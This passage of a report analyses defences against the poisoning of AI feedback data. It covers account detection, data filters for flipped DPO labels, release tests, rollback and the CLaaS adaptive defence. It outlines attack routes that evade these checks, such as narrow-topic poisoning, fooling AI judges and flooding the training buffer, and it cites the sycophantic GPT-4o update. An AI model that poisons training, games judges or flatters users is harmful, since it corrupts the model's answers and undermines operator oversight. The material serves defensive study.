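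The networks also tried to avoid detection. One company used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise its activity as a single campaign. A reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic does not say how many such accounts it misses or how many honest customers it flags, so other operators can't judge from its report how well its detection methods work.

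### Searching the training data

An operator can also ignore the accounts and look for poisoned items in the data itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four kinds of filter on poisoned DPO data, in which the attacker had added a trigger to some prompts and flipped their labels. In the table, *loss* measures how badly the model's predictions fit an item.

| What the filter looks for | Result |
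|---|---|
| A separate group in the model's internal representations | No clear separation, even with 5% of the data poisoned |
| Items that push the weights in similar directions | The groups that were mostly poison contained only one to five items |
| Items with unusually high loss | Missed most of the poison |
| Items with unusually low loss | Found about 60% of the poison chosen by one method, but little of the rest |

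The first two filters came from image recognition, where a trigger becomes such a strong sign of the wrong category that the model's internal representations of poisoned pictures are clearly separate from those of clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models. They tested models that had about seven billion parameters and are now old, so newer detectors may do better on newer models.

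Even catching 60% of the poisoned comparisons may not help. If 5% of about 42,500 comparisons were poisoned, that would be about 2,130. If the filter removed a tenth of the data, it would discard about 1,280 of them, along with nearly 3,000 honest comparisons. The 850 poisoned comparisons left would make up 2.2% of the remaining data, and an attack using the same selection method had worked with 0.5%.

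An *influence estimate* predicts how much a single training item changes the finished model. Pathmanathan and colleagues used simple estimates to choose which labels to flip, and an operator could use similar ones to choose which ratings to check by hand. One such estimate is how strongly a label contradicts the model's prediction, because surprising votes generally change the model more in DPO, as they do in reward model training. Ranking votes this way would put many hostile ones near the top, along with those of everyone who honestly disagrees with the majority.

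### Honest users among the suspects

Because most ratings are honest, even an accurate filter will mostly flag honest ratings. Suppose 1,000 out of a million ratings are hostile, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It will flag 900 hostile ratings and 19,980 honest ones, so about 96% of the flagged ratings are honest. Checking them all by hand, at a minute each, would take nearly 350 hours.

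The errors would also fall mainly on certain groups. A filter based on disagreement will flag people with minority tastes or views much more often than everyone else, and one based on coordination will flag people who act together for good reasons. Thirty pupils in a class may share a network and a school subscription, and paste the same homework question into a chatbot within the same ten minutes. Members of a patients' forum may all downvote an outdated medical answer on the day someone posts it there. If the operator deletes those ratings, it loses feedback from the people most likely to know the answer is wrong.

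### Tests before release

OpenAI's automatic tests, expert testers and small user trials failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI also had safety evaluations. The ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial with volunteers before some releases. These changes should help catch a shift that shows up in most conversations. They offer less protection against an attack limited to one subject, because a tester would have to ask about that subject to notice it. Hostile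 users could also volunteer for the trial.

Jackson and colleagues describe a faster process at Cursor. The company runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Such tests can catch a general loss of ability but can easily miss a narrow change.

Suppose an attack spoils every answer on a subject that makes up one in 10,000 prompts. A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary traffic has only about a 10% chance of including that subject. On average, the attack would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, but a score of around 80% typically varies by about 1.3 points from one random set of 1,000 questions to another. A benchmark of 30,000 questions would probably include the subject, but the drop in the average score would still be too small to notice.

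An attacker normally has to rate responses related to the target subject, so an operator can use the feedback to choose what to test. The operator could write new questions on the subjects in each batch of feedback, starting with those where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings, and compare the old and new models' answers. This would probably have caught the false claims about wags, because every hostile prompt mentioned the animal. It would work less well for insecure code, because the reviewer would also have to recognise the flaw.

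### Staged release, delay and rollback

In a staged release, a few users get the new version before everyone else. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update before it recognised the problem, so a longer first stage would have exposed fewer people. But staging only helps if someone notices the problem before the wider release. Cursor noticed that Composer's rate of edits was falling because it was already measuring that rate. Insecure code could go unnoticed because users may not complain about it.

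Delay gives the operator time to find linked accounts before their ratings have any effect. However, Cursor wants each version of Composer to learn from reactions to its own output. Jackson and colleagues explain that older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a new version every five hours, week-old feedback would be on a model about 34 versions back. Releasing one version a week would avoid this mismatch but lose most of the speed.

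An operator can roll back to an earlier version if they know which one is clean. If an attack went unnoticed for two weeks at Cursor's pace, there would be 67 versions to consider. The operator would also need a record of which ratings went into each version. Without one, the next round of training could use the hostile ratings again and bring the problem back.

### Defences that learn from attacks

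Slow checks leave a service exposed while an attacker keeps trying new methods. *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that learns as attacks arrive. A small model, Qwen3-8B, has to obey several rules set by the operator. In each of 100 scenarios, another model plays a hostile user and tries to make Qwen3-8B break a rule. The attacker gets up to three attempts and learns the result of each.

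A program checks every response against the rules and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. CLaaS stores the results in a buffer and repeatedly draws batches of 32 to train a small set of extra weights, which it loads into the running model. The most successful version used *self-distillation*, in which a slowly changing copy of the model receives the program's feedback on an earlier response and the main model is trained to match the copy's predictions.

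The table shows how often the model followed the rules. The middle column gives its average result in tests run during training, using scenarios it had not yet encountered. The last column shows how far its performance on earlier scenarios fell from its best.

| Method | All scenarios, after training | Scenarios not yet seen | Decline on earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
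| Past attacks kept in the prompt | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

The 61.2% figure better indicates how well the defence would work against something new. Keeping past attacks in the prompt did not help. Fallah and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker needs only one weakness, while the defender has to obey every rule at once, and new scenarios combine the rules in new ways.

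The system needed a second high-end graphics chip for training, but training added little delay because it ran alongside the conversations. The model could also collapse if the learning rate was too high, and REINFORCE++ collapsed when the system reused each example for up to 50 updates instead of 25.

This training may also make the model less useful, which is harder to notice. Every user message in training was hostile, and after each failure the feedback described the message as an attack, so the model might become suspicious of ordinary users. Fallah and colleagues measured only how well it resisted attacks.

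Fallah and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could poison the defence's own learning. In their experiment, the attacker could not influence the program that assigned the rewards, so each attack mostly supplied accurate training data. Few real services have a program that can judge every response correctly. Fallah and colleagues want later versions to learn from signals in the model's environment, and note that self-distillation can use the verdicts of AI judges. An attacker who could fool such a judge might get it to reward responses that break the rules, or to treat harmless requests as attacks until the model refused them for everyone.

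The buffer would be another target. It holds 512 examples and discards the oldest first, so a burst of 512 hostile messages could push out everything else. When traffic is light, even a single message could have a large effect. With self-distillation, an example can stay in the buffer for up to 50 updates. It would be used about three times in that period if the buffer is full, but in every update if the buffer contains only 32 examples.

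An operator could reduce these risks by applying what the defence learns from an attack immediately to the account that sent it, and to other users only after testing the updated model on ordinary requests. An attacker who poisoned the update would mostly affect their own account until those tests were complete.
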